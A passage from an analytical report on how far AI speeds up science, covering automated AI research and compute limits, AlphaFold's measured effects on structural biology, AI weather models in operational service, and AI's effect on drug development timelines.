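One reply is that researchers can run smaller experiments. They already train series of small models to predict how a large one will perform. Whitfill and Wu point out that if a test with a thousandth of the compute predicts the full-sized result accurately, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-sized test would use. This raises the ceiling only once unless AI keeps getting better at predicting from small tests. A company that tested only small models could also underrate ideas that bring large gains only at large scale. Chan and colleagues give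 the example of the transformer, the design behind current language models, which brings large gains with a lot of compute but relatively small ones with little.

Another reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026. That helps a great deal if researchers can keep learning from models of that level. But companies put the savings into training stronger models, so the reduction doesn't help if each experiment has to use a fixed fraction of the compute in the largest training runs.

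Chan and colleagues calculate how fast AI could progress without a ceiling. Each improvement in AI adds automated research labour but also makes the next improvement harder to find. In their central estimates, drawn from studies of three areas of AI research, the extra labour would outweigh the added difficulty, although the uncertainty ranges for two of the areas include the opposite result. The first doubling of efficiency would take 4.5 months, and each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

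The calculation leaves out limits on compute and data, so it can't rule out that Amdahl's law applies. By the ninth doubling, efficiency would be doubling in about 15 days, much less time than a full training run takes now. Nearly all later gains would have to come from small experiments, changes to existing models or far shorter training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models how AI reasoning could replace human reasoning in research, also leaves out experimental compute.

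Using current data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in staff or compute if each one-point rise in the Epoch index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on the speedups that engineers report, they roughly estimate the actual gain since coding agents arrived at 9%, and it has been rising. They say a better answer would require companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI agents.

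## Structural biology before and after AlphaFold

AI research, including most of its testing, is done on computers. Structural biology, by contrast, is a laboratory science, and it shows what happens when AI makes one step of such a science thousands of times faster. Structural biologists find the three-dimensional shapes, or structures, of proteins, the molecules that carry out most of the functions of living cells. In July 2021, Google DeepMind published online hundreds of thousands of structures predicted by its AI system AlphaFold 2. Economists have since studied how biologists used them.

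### How biologists measure a structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually several hundred, that folds into a particular shape. The shape determines what the protein does and which other molecules it binds. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but the shape is much harder to find.

To measure a protein's structure, a team puts the protein's gene into bacteria or other cells, grows them, and purifies the protein they make. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, the team then crystallizes the protein and fires X-rays through the crystals. The crystals scatter the X-rays into a pattern, and a computer calculates the atoms' positions from the pattern. The pattern records how strong the scattered waves are but not how their peaks line up, and the calculation needs both. Crystallographers usually solve this problem by molecular replacement, starting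 from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, that worked only if someone had already measured the structure of a protein that shared at least about 30% of its amino acid sequence with the new one.

Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) needs no crystals. Researchers freeze many copies of the protein in a thin film of ice, combine hundreds of thousands of images into a three-dimensional map, and fit the atoms into the map. Nuclear magnetic resonance also works for small proteins.

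Determining one protein structure can take months to years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Many attempts fail. The Protein Structure Initiative, an American programme for producing structures in bulk, completed structures for fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected, according to *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026).

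### The archive behind AlphaFold

Since the 1990s, biologists have had to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publishing it. The archive holds roughly 130,000 unique protein structures, which would cost about $13 billion to measure again at $100,000 each. AlphaFold 2 learned from the structures released by April 2018 and from its own most confident predictions for proteins whose structures nobody had measured.

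To predict a structure, AlphaFold 2 compares the protein with related proteins in other species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a matching mutation in the other. Pairs that change together across many species therefore show which parts of the chain are close to each other. A neural network combines this information with what it learned from the archive.

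The archive also made a fair test possible. Every two years since 1994, teams in a competition called CASP have predicted structures that laboratories had measured but not yet released. The organisers score predictions out of 100 and have long treated 90 as equal to experimental accuracy. Through 2016, the winners' average rarely exceeded 40. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 in 2020.

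In the essay *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026), head of science at Google DeepMind, says protein folding was well suited to AI because it had a vast number of possible answers, a clear measure of success and decades of data. Few laboratory sciences have all three, so AlphaFold's success is weak evidence of what AI can do in fields without comparable data.

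AlphaFold replaced the work of getting a first model of a protein's shape. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reports that a prediction takes minutes or hours. Cutting the task from six months to three hours makes it about 1,500 times faster, and cutting it from five years to ten minutes makes it about 260,000 times faster. Both figures apply only where a prediction can replace a measurement.

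### Confidence scores and limits

AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. Above 70, the path of the chain is usually reliable, and above 90, the finer details usually are too. Scores below 50 often mark stretches that have no fixed shape. A separate score estimates the error in the relative positions of different parts of the protein. In the 530,495 proteins that Mohnen and Gans studied, an average of 87% of each protein's amino acids scored at least 70.

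AlphaFold's predictions are sometimes wrong even where its confidence scores are high. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predictions with experiments, in which AlphaFold had clearly misplaced an estimated 10% of the amino acids it was very confident about. Such errors matter little to a biologist who wants a rough idea of what a protein does, but they can mislead a chemist designing a drug to fit a particular pocket.

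Many proteins also change shape as they work. *Toward Experiment-Guided AlphaFold* (2026), from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA), explains that AlphaFold tends to predict only the dominant shape and ignores experimental conditions that can alter it. ISTA researchers have developed a way to guide AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data.

AlphaFold 2 was also mainly a tool for single chains, although many proteins work in groups. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with each other and with DNA, RNA and possible drugs. Mutations are difficult for AlphaFold 2 because it relies on patterns across whole protein families, and changing one amino acid hardly alters them. Google DeepMind built a separate model, AlphaMissense, to predict whether such a change is likely to cause disease.

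By 2026, predicting the main shape of an ordinary protein had become routine. Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* (2026) describes ESMFold2, one of several successors to AlphaFold. In February, Google DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs announced a system that precisely predicts how proteins interact with possible drugs. According to Scientific American, the results impressed specialists, but the company has kept the system to itself, so others can't easily reproduce them. In August, news broke that Google DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, told Scientific American that Google DeepMind had achieved its goal, but that predicting how proteins change shape and bind other molecules was not fully solved.

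### The claim of a billion years of PhD research

A popular claim, attributed to Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, is that AlphaFold did a billion years of PhD research. The calculation seems to be that a PhD student needs about five years to find one structure, and AlphaFold predicted about 200 million:

200 million structures × 5 years = 1 billion years

The multiplication is correct, but it overstates the time saved because biologists would never have measured most of these proteins. Even at five years each, the roughly 130,000 unique structures from half a century of experiments represent only 650,000 years of work. Mohnen and Gans's data imply that biologists measured about 1,200 proteins a year for the first time between 2017 and 2025, counting only the well-documented proteins in the sample. If AlphaFold had replaced all of that work for five years, it would have saved about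 30,000 PhD-years.

The five-year average is also doubtful. Proteins that share more than 30% of their amino acids almost always fold in the same way, so measuring one protein's structure gives a rough model of many relatives. Hill and Stein report that 40% of the proteins in a large curated database already had a close relative with a measured structure. But a student could not determine the structures of some proteins even with far more than five years.

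The claim also equates a prediction with a measurement. An experiment can show a protein bound to a particular drug or changing shape in acid, which AlphaFold 2 was not built to predict. Finally, the total grows with every new batch of predictions. By the same arithmetic, the billion structures predicted in 2026 represent five billion years of PhD research, but biologists have not learned five times as much from them. The figure reflects the large number of predictions and is a poor measure of how much sooner biologists finish their research.

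### Comparing proteins and researchers

Case reports can show how AlphaFold helps. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer for fertilisation, but not how Bouncer recognises sperm. AlphaFold's predicted structure of another protein, Tmem81, led the team to propose that three sperm proteins join together to recognise Bouncer, and further experiments supported the idea. The case does not show how often AlphaFold leads to such discoveries, or whether the team would soon have found the answer without it.

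Economists can address those questions with a *natural experiment*, an event that affects some problems and not others, which lets them compare the two. AlphaFold's release was one because it gave biologists much more new information about some proteins than about others.

Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024. About 8% already had a measured structure when AlphaFold's predictions came out, so a prediction added little. Hill and Stein used these proteins as a comparison group and tested whether research grew faster on the others, which had no measured structure before and now had a predicted one.

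Mohnen and Gans tested whether experiments increased more after 2021 for proteins with better AlphaFold predictions. They measured the quality of a prediction by the share of the protein's amino acids with a confidence score of at least 70, and they controlled for protein length, earlier research, links to disease and other features.

The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, instead compared researchers and papers linked to AlphaFold 2 with the rest of structural biology. In *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) traced these links through citations in papers, patents and clinical articles. This is a weaker design, because scientists chose whether to use AlphaFold, and the more productive ones may have adopted it sooner. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers with similar earlier careers, but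 acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect.

| Study | Comparison | Measured structures | Papers | Patents | Drug or clinical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Proteins without an earlier structure, against those with one | No clear change in the overall rate | 16–25% more, and 35–40% more by 2024 | Not studied separately | No detectable change in early drug tests |
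| Mohnen and Gans | Proteins with a fully usable prediction, against those with none | 41% more in total; 64% more on proteins already measured; no rise in first structures | A smaller rise than for structures | Not studied | Not studied |
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Researchers and papers linked to AlphaFold 2, against other structural biology | 45–49% more | 2.5% more per researcher | 23–34% more likely to receive a patent citation | Papers about twice as likely to receive a clinical citation; no rise for researchers |

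### Did biologists measure more structures?

The structure counts measure different things, which is why they seem to disagree. Hill and Stein counted all new structures except near-duplicates and those of the Covid-19 virus, and found almost the same rate before and after July 2021. Mohnen and Gans's 41% is a comparison between proteins with good predictions and proteins with poor ones. It could come from more work on the first group, less on the second, or both.

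The 41% also compares two extremes, and very few proteins have no usable prediction. The difference between the top and bottom quarters of proteins by prediction quality is 14%, and even that depends on the statistical adjustments. In the raw data, total deposits rose most for the proteins with the worst predictions. Mohnen and Gans attribute this to improvements in cryo-EM for large proteins and those embedded in cell membranes. Their adjustments for this are reasonable, and the result holds up in several checks but is less direct than Hill and Stein's count.

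Biologists kept measuring structures whose predictions they could look up, partly because AlphaFold helps with the measuring. It supplies the starting model for molecular replacement, even when no similar protein has a measured structure. Before the release, crystallographers used molecular replacement about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a measured relative than for those with one. By early 2024, the gap was below 10 points. Among molecular-replacement structures without a measured relative whose depositors named a starting model, more than half started from an AlphaFold prediction.

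A difficult step therefore became easier, but the total number of structures hardly changed. This suggests that other steps, such as making and crystallising the protein, limited output, or that laboratories had no more staff and money than before. Biologists may also have spent the time saved on harder structures, a shift that would not show up in a simple count.

Mohnen and Gans find some evidence of that. For proteins with good predictions, structures showing a new shape of a known protein rose by 41%, and those with a biologically relevant molecule attached rose by 22%. AlphaFold 2 does not predict either of these. But structures from protein families that nobody had measured fell by 49%, and those with new folds fell by 62%. First structures of any kind fell by 31%, although a check on earlier years suggests that part of this decline began before AlphaFold.

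Ampudia Vicente and Richardson find the opposite, that researchers linked to AlphaFold work on more unusual proteins. The studies measure novelty differently, and adventurous researchers may be more likely to cite AlphaFold. Mohnen and Gans avoid that problem by comparing proteins, so their result deserves more weight. If it is right, AlphaFold could make future progress harder, because later models will train on an archive with fewer unfamiliar proteins.

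Qian's *AI in the lab* (2026) also finds that AlphaFold replaces some experiments. According to Hill and Stein, the paper shows that within narrow classes of proteins, structural biologists moved away from proteins that AlphaFold predicted with an average confidence score above 90, especially when few other researchers needed the structure. Hill and Stein themselves saw almost no such shift across the whole field, where the average score of newly measured proteins fell by only one point, but a field-wide average can easily hide shifts within small classes. Mohnen and Gans suggest that replacement is strongest for X-ray work on very well predicted proteins, and that AlphaFold mostly assists other experiments.

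Cavalli's *Responding to Advances in AI* studied the laboratories that had competed against the first AlphaFold at CASP in 2018. Laboratory heads with broad expertise shrank their teams, while specialists expanded theirs and hired more computer scientists. This shows that research groups can reorganise when AI solves the problem they were working on, but the study did not measure how many structures, papers or patents followed.

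### Papers, patents and clinical work

Hill and Stein's clearest positive result is an increase in papers about what proteins do, excluding papers that report a structure. After the release, the number of these papers rose by 16–25% for proteins that had lacked a structure, relative to proteins that already had one. The increase is 7–17% if proteins related to one with a measured structure also count as already having a structure.

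This is a relative increase, so the total number of papers may have grown much less. Suppose each group starts with 100 papers a year, and ten papers' worth of effort then moves from the comparison group to the other. The counts become 90 and 110, a relative increase of 22%, but the total is still 200. Before AlphaFold, proteins with measured structures also had 9 to 18 times as many papers each as those without, so the total number of papers on proteins rose by only about 6–14% if work on the comparison group was unaffected, and possibly not at all if researchers just changed subject.

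How much of the shift AlphaFold caused is also somewhat uncertain. Only about 2% of the papers in 2024 cited one of its main publications, far too few to account for a relative increase of 35–40% by themselves, though many biologists probably use the predictions without citing them. Two findings support a causal effect. The two groups followed similar trends before 2021, and papers on proteins without an earlier structure were about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold.

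Mohnen and Gans's finding that the number of first structures did not rise is compatible with this. A biologist who wants to know what a protein does can start from a predicted structure and never measure the actual one. AlphaFold can therefore lead biologists to study a wider range of proteins but measure the structures of a narrower range.

The evidence on patents comes only from Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, who found similar increases for other recent advances in structural biology. Inventors may just be more likely to cite research that uses new methods. The clinical results are mixed. Papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely as others to be cited in a clinical article, but researchers who used it received no more clinical citations than their peers. If AlphaFold were already speeding up their progress towards the clinic, both figures should have risen, though clinical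 citations are so rare that a small effect could go unnoticed.

Hill and Stein looked for an effect earlier in drug development, in published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein. They found no detectable increase in these tests up to 2024 for proteins that had gained a structure. The estimate is imprecise, and companies keep many of their tests private. Still, the result makes sense, because drug developers also need to know what a protein does and whether it plays a part in a disease. Biologists have to establish that with experiments on cells and animals. Papers linking proteins with newly predicted structures to disease have begun to increase.

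### A large task speedup and a small measured effect

AlphaFold made getting a usable protein model at least a thousand times faster. In the three years or so after its release, the number of measured structures hardly changed, papers on the proteins that benefited most rose by 16–25% relative to papers on other proteins, and early drug testing showed no clear change. These figures don't show how much sooner biologists finished their projects, which no study measured.

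Amdahl's law shows how such different numbers can be consistent. If getting a structure instantly let biologists finish 16–25% more projects, finding the structure must have taken about 14–20% of their time before. The share surely varies, from almost nothing in projects that never needed a structure to most of the work in projects that could not start without one. An average across hundreds of thousands of proteins hides the projects where the share was large, and natural experiments also miss any benefit that reached all proteins equally.

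The studies also cover only a few years. Biologists first measured the structure of HIV protease, an enzyme that the virus needs to multiply, in 1989. Regulators approved saquinavir, the first drug designed to block it, in 1995, after speeding up their review because of the AIDS epidemic. Drug development more often takes 10 to 15 years, so a drug that began with a structure from AlphaFold's 2021 release would normally reach patients in the 2030s.

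## Operational records from weather forecasting

A ten-day weather forecast can be checked within ten days, whereas it will take years to learn whether AlphaFold's structures lead to better drugs. Weather centres score their forecasts continually, so the field has an unusually good record of what AI has changed. AI models have run in daily service since 2025 at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The simulation behind a forecast now takes minutes instead of an hour. Forecasts stay useful for roughly half a day to a day longer, and accuracy seems to be improving two or three times as fast as before.

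### How AI changes the forecasting chain

Allen, Markou and colleagues, in *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction*, describe how centres make a conventional forecast:

1. They collect observations from satellites, weather stations, ships, aircraft and balloons.
2. They combine the observations with the previous forecast to estimate the present state of the whole atmosphere. Meteorologists call this step data assimilation and its result an analysis.
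3. A supercomputer starts from the analysis and solves the equations of fluid motion and heat, step by step, up to 15 days ahead.

Weather services then adjust the output for local conditions. Centres also run the forecast dozens of times from slightly different starting points. If the forecasts in this *ensemble* diverge quickly, the weather is hard to predict.

Most AI weather models replace only the third step, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast and GenCast and ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). AIFS takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and uses the result to make the next prediction. Forty predictions make a ten-day forecast. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model learned mainly from the years 1979 to 2022 of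 ERA5, a *reanalysis*, or reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF made ERA5 by running one version of its physical model over decades of old observations.

Google's WeatherNext 3, launched in September 2026, also reads satellite images directly, but it still needs an analysis to start from. Aardvark Weather, built by Allen and colleagues, replaces the whole forecasting chain. One part of its neural network estimates the present state from raw observations, another moves that state forward a day at a time, and a third produces local forecasts. In tests on the weather of 2018, Aardvark matched or beat NOAA's physical model at most lead times, using about 8% of the observations available to conventional systems. ECMWF's physical model was still better overall.

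Replacing the whole chain also lets developers tune all of it for one purpose. Tuning Aardvark to forecast the next day's temperature cut its errors by 6% worldwide. But Aardvark's grid points are about 170 km apart. It also learned from ERA5, so it needs a physical model for training even though it can forecast without one.

### The speedup of one forecast

AIFS produces a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on one A100 chip. An ECMWF timeline lists two minutes for an AI forecast and an hour for a physical one, a 30-fold speedup. ECMWF (2025) reports that the ensemble version is more than 10 times faster than the physical ensemble and uses about 1,000 times less energy. Part of the improvement comes from the AI ensemble's coarser grid, which has points 31 km apart instead of 9 km and therefore about a twelfth as many.

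NOAA's single AI forecast, AIGFS, uses 0.3% of the computing of its physics-based counterpart, according to TechSpot. The AI ensemble, AIGEFS, uses 9% of its counterpart's, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). Neither figure includes training, which for AIFS takes about three days on a supercomputer.

A faster simulation shortens the wait for a forecast only slightly, because forecasters still have to wait for the analysis. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) explains that ECMWF's analysis uses observations made up to three hours after the time it describes, and that producing and publishing it takes another three hours. If the simulation then takes an hour, the forecast is ready seven hours after its starting time. Cutting the simulation to two minutes reduces this to about six hours, a 1.16-fold speedup.

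WeatherNext 3 uses satellite images that are about an hour old and issues a new forecast every hour instead of every six. For rain, this gives two to three hours more lead time than running the same model every six hours.

When each forecast takes little computing, forecasters can also run more of them. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that its cyclone model produced 50 possible futures for each storm in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. The larger number makes it easier to see rare but dangerous outcomes, such as a storm that strengthens very quickly.

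### The gain in accuracy

Meteorologists express accuracy gains either as a percentage cut in error or as extra lead time. If a new model's four-day forecast is as good as the old model's three-day forecast, the gain is one day. The faster errors grow over the forecast period, the less lead time a given percentage cut adds. Rasp and colleagues equate a 5% improvement in forecasts of the upper atmosphere with six hours of lead time, which implies that errors there grow by about 23% a day. For ocean waves, *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) equates a 10% improvement with one day, which implies growth of about 11% a day.

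The table gives the gains the developers report. The NOAA results come from insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), and the wave result comes from *Implementation of AIFS v2* by Clare, Hahner and colleagues.

| System | In service since | Compared with | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS, single forecast | 25 February 2025 | ECMWF's physical model | 12 to 24 hours, several days ahead |
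| AIFS, ensemble | 1 July 2025 | Physical ensembles | Up to 20% on many measures |
| AIGFS | 17 December 2025 | NOAA's physical model | Comparable accuracy |
| AIGEFS | 17 December 2025 | NOAA's physical ensemble | 18 to 24 hours |
| AIFS version 2, single forecast | 12 May 2026 | ECMWF's upgraded physical model | Errors in wave height about 10% lower |
| WeatherNext 3 | 3 September 2026 | WeatherNext 2 | About 5%, or 6 hours, in the upper atmosphere |

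NOAA also runs a hybrid that pools the AI ensemble with the physical one. In early tests the hybrid consistently beat both ensembles, so the physical simulations still add useful information.

The US National Hurricane Center tests hurricane models independently of their developers by scoring every model against the storm's reconstructed path. In the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks slightly better than the centre's official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead, and was the only model in the comparison to do so, according to Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*. By early September 2026, its lead over the official track forecasts had reached as much as 30% at five days, according to Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*.

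The scoring isn't fully independent, because Cangialosi, Martinez and James Franklin, who supplied the 2026 scores, also co-wrote Google DeepMind's paper on the model. The centre's forecasters also began using AI models in 2025, so the official forecasts are not an AI-free baseline. If the models improved those forecasts, the comparison understates what AI contributed.

AI has done less well at predicting how strong a storm will become. Google DeepMind's model was only about as accurate as the official forecasts in 2026. ECMWF's AI model had been less accurate in 2025 than a simple estimate based on past storms. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction that reduced its model's intensity errors by a factor of three when the developers applied it to the 2025 storms.

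### The speedup of weather research

The rate at which forecast accuracy improves can give a rough estimate of how fast weather research moves, which the speed or accuracy of a single forecast doesn't measure. Rasp and colleagues cite a traditional pace of one extra day of useful forecast per decade, or 2.4 hours a year. At that pace, the six hours that WeatherNext 3 gained over WeatherNext 2 would have taken two and a half years. Google published the two models' papers a little over a year apart, which gives a field speedup of about 2. Counting from the launch of Google's *WeatherNext 2* (2025) in November 2025, the interval is nine and a half months and the speedup is about 3.

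This is one step by one developer. It also involved a larger model and more data, and later steps may be smaller. The first AI models brought a larger jump. The 12 to 24 hours that AIFS gained over the physical model equal 5 to 10 years of progress at the old pace, and Google DeepMind describes its extra day of accuracy for cyclones as a decade's worth. But a field can switch from physical to learned models only once, so the size of that jump is a poor guide to the rate of progress afterwards.

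Records of model development show a smaller change. Allen and colleagues note that one upgrade of ECMWF's physical model improved forecasts of surface weather by 2 to 6% and took a large team more than a year. Training AIFS takes three days, but developing it takes far longer. ECMWF began a prototype in early 2023, published experimental forecasts from October 2023, and put the first version into service in February 2025. Version 2 followed almost 15 months later. Major versions of AIFS have therefore not arrived much faster than upgrades of the physical model, although each has brought large gains or new abilities, such as forecasting waves and snow cover.

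Testing may be getting shorter. Users had about one working month to try AIFS version 2 before its launch, according to ECMWF's timeline (2026). Under ECMWF's plans (2026), the next upgrade of the physical model will have a six-month trial, and the one after that will probably have to wait for a new supercomputer. The two trials are not equivalent, however, because the six-month one introduces a new data format that will require many users to change their own software.

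Sharing models also saves time. NOAA made the AI ensemble in its development project by further training Google DeepMind's publicly released GraphCast on recent American analyses, rather than building a model from scratch.

### Physical models, observations and rare events

AI models still depend on the physical models they outperform, and an improvement in a physical model can make their forecasts worse. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) describes a test, run before ECMWF upgraded its physical model in May 2026, that started five AI models from two months of the new analyses. The physical model's own forecasts improved, but two of the AI models did only about as well as before, and three did worse, including GraphCast and the AIFS version then in service. These three had received extra training on earlier ECMWF analyses, which made them more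 accurate but more sensitive to changes in the analysis. Clare and colleagues found that errors in AIFS's temperature forecasts rose by up to 20%. ECMWF retrained AIFS on samples of the new analyses and stopped running the four outside models.

Such problems sometimes appear only after launch. In 2025, a change in how the physical model represented soil moisture led AIFS to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system, a fault described as "rain pox" in slides from ECMWF (2026). ECMWF released a corrected version that August, six months after AIFS entered service.

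Better software can't replace missing observations. When Allen and colleagues retrained Aardvark's first stage without satellite data, errors in its estimate of the present atmosphere rose by 66% to 331%, depending on the quantity. Weather station networks are densest mainly in Europe and North America. WeatherNext 3 at first made large systematic errors in places such as the Andes and the Himalayas, which its developers reduced by adding artificial station readings taken from physical analyses. A new satellite instrument also has no archive of past readings for an AI model to learn from.

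Extreme weather is rare, so models have few examples to learn from and developers have few cases to test them on. AIFS predicts heavy rain too rarely and does worse than the physical model when more than 10 mm falls in a day. One likely reason is that its training penalises the square of each error. When the location of a downpour is uncertain, forecasting moderate rain over a wide area carries a lower expected penalty than forecasting heavy rain in one place. Rasp and colleagues left extreme rain out of their evaluation of WeatherNext 3 because it is too rare to give reliable scores.

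Learned models can still predict some events unlike any in their training data. Moldovan and colleagues describe a record snowstorm on the American Gulf Coast in January 2025 that AIFS forecast ten days ahead, earlier than the physical model did. This single success doesn't show how often AIFS forecasts such storms correctly or predicts ones that never come.

Some tests also have to wait for the right season. Developers can quickly test a model on a full year of archived weather, as Rasp and colleagues did for 2024. But their live comparison with AIFS covered only six weeks of July and August 2026, so it included no northern winter. The samples of new analyses that ECMWF used to retrain AIFS contained only one winter month. Clare and colleagues think this explains why the retrained model's Arctic temperature forecasts remained slightly worse. Hurricane forecasters get one season a year, and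 a quiet season provides little evidence.

### Why climate projections take longer to validate

A weather forecast describes particular days, whereas a climate projection describes the typical weather of future decades. A centre that issues a ten-day forecast twice a day can check about 730 of them in a year. It can check a projection of average conditions over the next 30 years only once, when those years have passed. Even that check is hard to interpret, because a projection assumes a certain level of greenhouse gas emissions. If actual emissions differ, an error in the projection may come from that assumption rather than from the model.

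Researchers can test a climate model on the past, for example by training it on data up to 1990 and comparing its results with the decades since. But the archive contains no examples of a world two or three degrees warmer than today's, and models that match the past equally well can disagree about such a world. In ECMWF's 2026 upgrade, a modest change in the starting data made some learned models worse, so a warmer climate could do the same. Physical models also have uncertain parts, such as clouds, but their basic equations should still hold in a warmer climate. Learned models don't automatically obey laws such as the conservation of mass.

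Small errors also matter more over decades. Suppose a learned model wrongly warms the air by a thousandth of a degree in each six-hour step. After ten days the error would be 0.04°C, too small for forecasters to notice. If nothing corrected the drift, it would reach 44°C after 30 years. Developers would catch an error that large, but a drift a hundred times smaller would add 0.4°C, which they could mistake for real warming.

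AI can still speed up the computing. Researchers could explore many more emission scenarios with a surrogate trained on a physical climate model than with the original, much as AI has reduced the computing needed for other simulations. But agreement between the two shows only that the surrogate reproduces the original's results, including its mistakes.

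## Drug discovery: pipeline records and clinical trials

Like climate scientists, drug developers wait years for the decisive test of a prediction. AI has shortened the first part of their work, designing a molecule. No one has yet shown that AI-designed molecules are more likely to help patients, and in late 2026 there was no agreed example of an approved AI-designed drug.

### The stages of a drug programme

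A programme starts with a *target*, usually a protein that plays a part in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, then improve it until they have a *candidate* worth testing in animals and people. Paul, Mytelka and colleagues (2010) published a widely used breakdown of the time each stage takes and the share of drugs that pass it in *How to Improve R&D Productivity*. They drew on industry benchmarks and data from their employer, Eli Lilly.

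| Stage | What happens | Typical time | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | Chemists find and improve a molecule that acts on the target | 4.5 years | 51% |
| Preclinical tests | Animal studies look for poisonous effects | 1 year | 69% |
| Phase 1 | A few dozen people, usually healthy, take the drug to test its safety | 1.5 years | 54% |
| Phase 2 | A hundred or more patients take it to see whether it works and at what dose | 2.5 years | 34% |
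| Phase 3 | Hundreds or thousands of patients take it or a comparison treatment | 2.5 years | 70% |
| Review | A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), examines the evidence | 1.5 years | 91% |

The stages add up to 13.5 years, not counting the research that identified the target. About 12% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market (0.54 × 0.34 × 0.70 × 0.91).

More recent figures are close to these. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to speed up clinical trials, gives an overall success rate of about 10% and a Phase 3 rate of 57.8%. Teslo's *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (2026) estimates that trials take about seven years and cost over $1 billion per drug. *Is machine learning taking over drug discovery?* attributes roughly a third of total time and cost to work before trials, a little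 less than the 41% of time in the table.

### Faster design compared with better results in Phase 2

If AI cuts the time to find a drug candidate from 4.5 years to 1.5 and nothing else changes, the whole programme shrinks from 13.5 years to 10.5, a project speedup of 1.29. Patients get each successful drug three years sooner. But if the industry still puts 100 drugs a year into Phase 1, it will still get about 12 approvals a year once the first drugs to arrive early have come through.

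If design instead takes as long as before, but 50% of drugs pass Phase 2 rather than 34%, approvals rise by 47%. The table compares these changes.

| Change | Years from target to approval | Approvals per 100 drugs entering Phase 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 11.7 |
| Candidate in a third of the time | 10.5 | 11.7 |
| Phase 2 success of 50% | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| Both | 10.5 | 17.2 |
| Phase 1 success of 85% | 13.5 | 18.4, with 57% more Phase 2 trials |

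The better Phase 2 success rate would also raise the number of drugs needing Phase 3 trials from 18 to 27 a year, but it would cut the number of Phase 2 trials per approval from 4.6 to 3.1. A higher Phase 1 success rate would not reduce the number of Phase 2 trials per approval.

Faster design could lead to more approvals if chemists used the time saved to produce three times as many candidates. The industry would then have to run three times as many trials to triple the number of approved drugs.

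A more detailed model supports the same conclusion. In *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), Andreas Bender, David Shaywitz and their co-authors compared equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate across the whole process. Improving the clinical success rate, especially around Phase 2, made the most difference, as Shaywitz explains in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026). Yet much AI work goes into finding molecules that bind to a target, because developers have plenty of labelled data for that task.

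### Did preclinical work fall from six years to 18 months?

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The company's paper *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* gives roughly 18 months from the discovery of the target to the choice of a drug candidate. This figure is the source of a popular claim that AI has cut the work before human trials from five or six years to 18 months.

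The usual five or six years run to the first human trial and include about a year of animal tests after chemists have chosen the candidate, while Insilico's 18 months end when the candidate is chosen. Choosing a candidate usually takes 4.5 years, so Insilico's task speedup was 3. The speedup may be somewhat larger, because Insilico's 18 months include finding the target and the 4.5 years do not. Insilico says it took just under 30 months to reach the first full human trial, a speedup of about 2.2.

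Both figures describe one programme that the company had an incentive to publicise, and no other team worked on the same target without AI for comparison. Computer-aided drug design has also fallen well short of plans. Jeb Keiper, chief executive of the drug company Nimbus Therapeutics, recalls that its founders planned to get five drug candidates in two years for $10 million, but got one in five years for $50 million (Keiper (2023)). Keiper still considers the venture a success because the company went on to use the discovery method it built, but the example shows that forecasts made before laboratory work begins can be far too optimistic.

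A twofold or threefold speedup in design is therefore believable in a favourable case. For rentosertib, though, those 18 months are only about a fifth of the programme's life so far. Insilico chose the candidate in early 2021, and almost six years later the drug still has to go through a large trial.

### What counts as an AI drug

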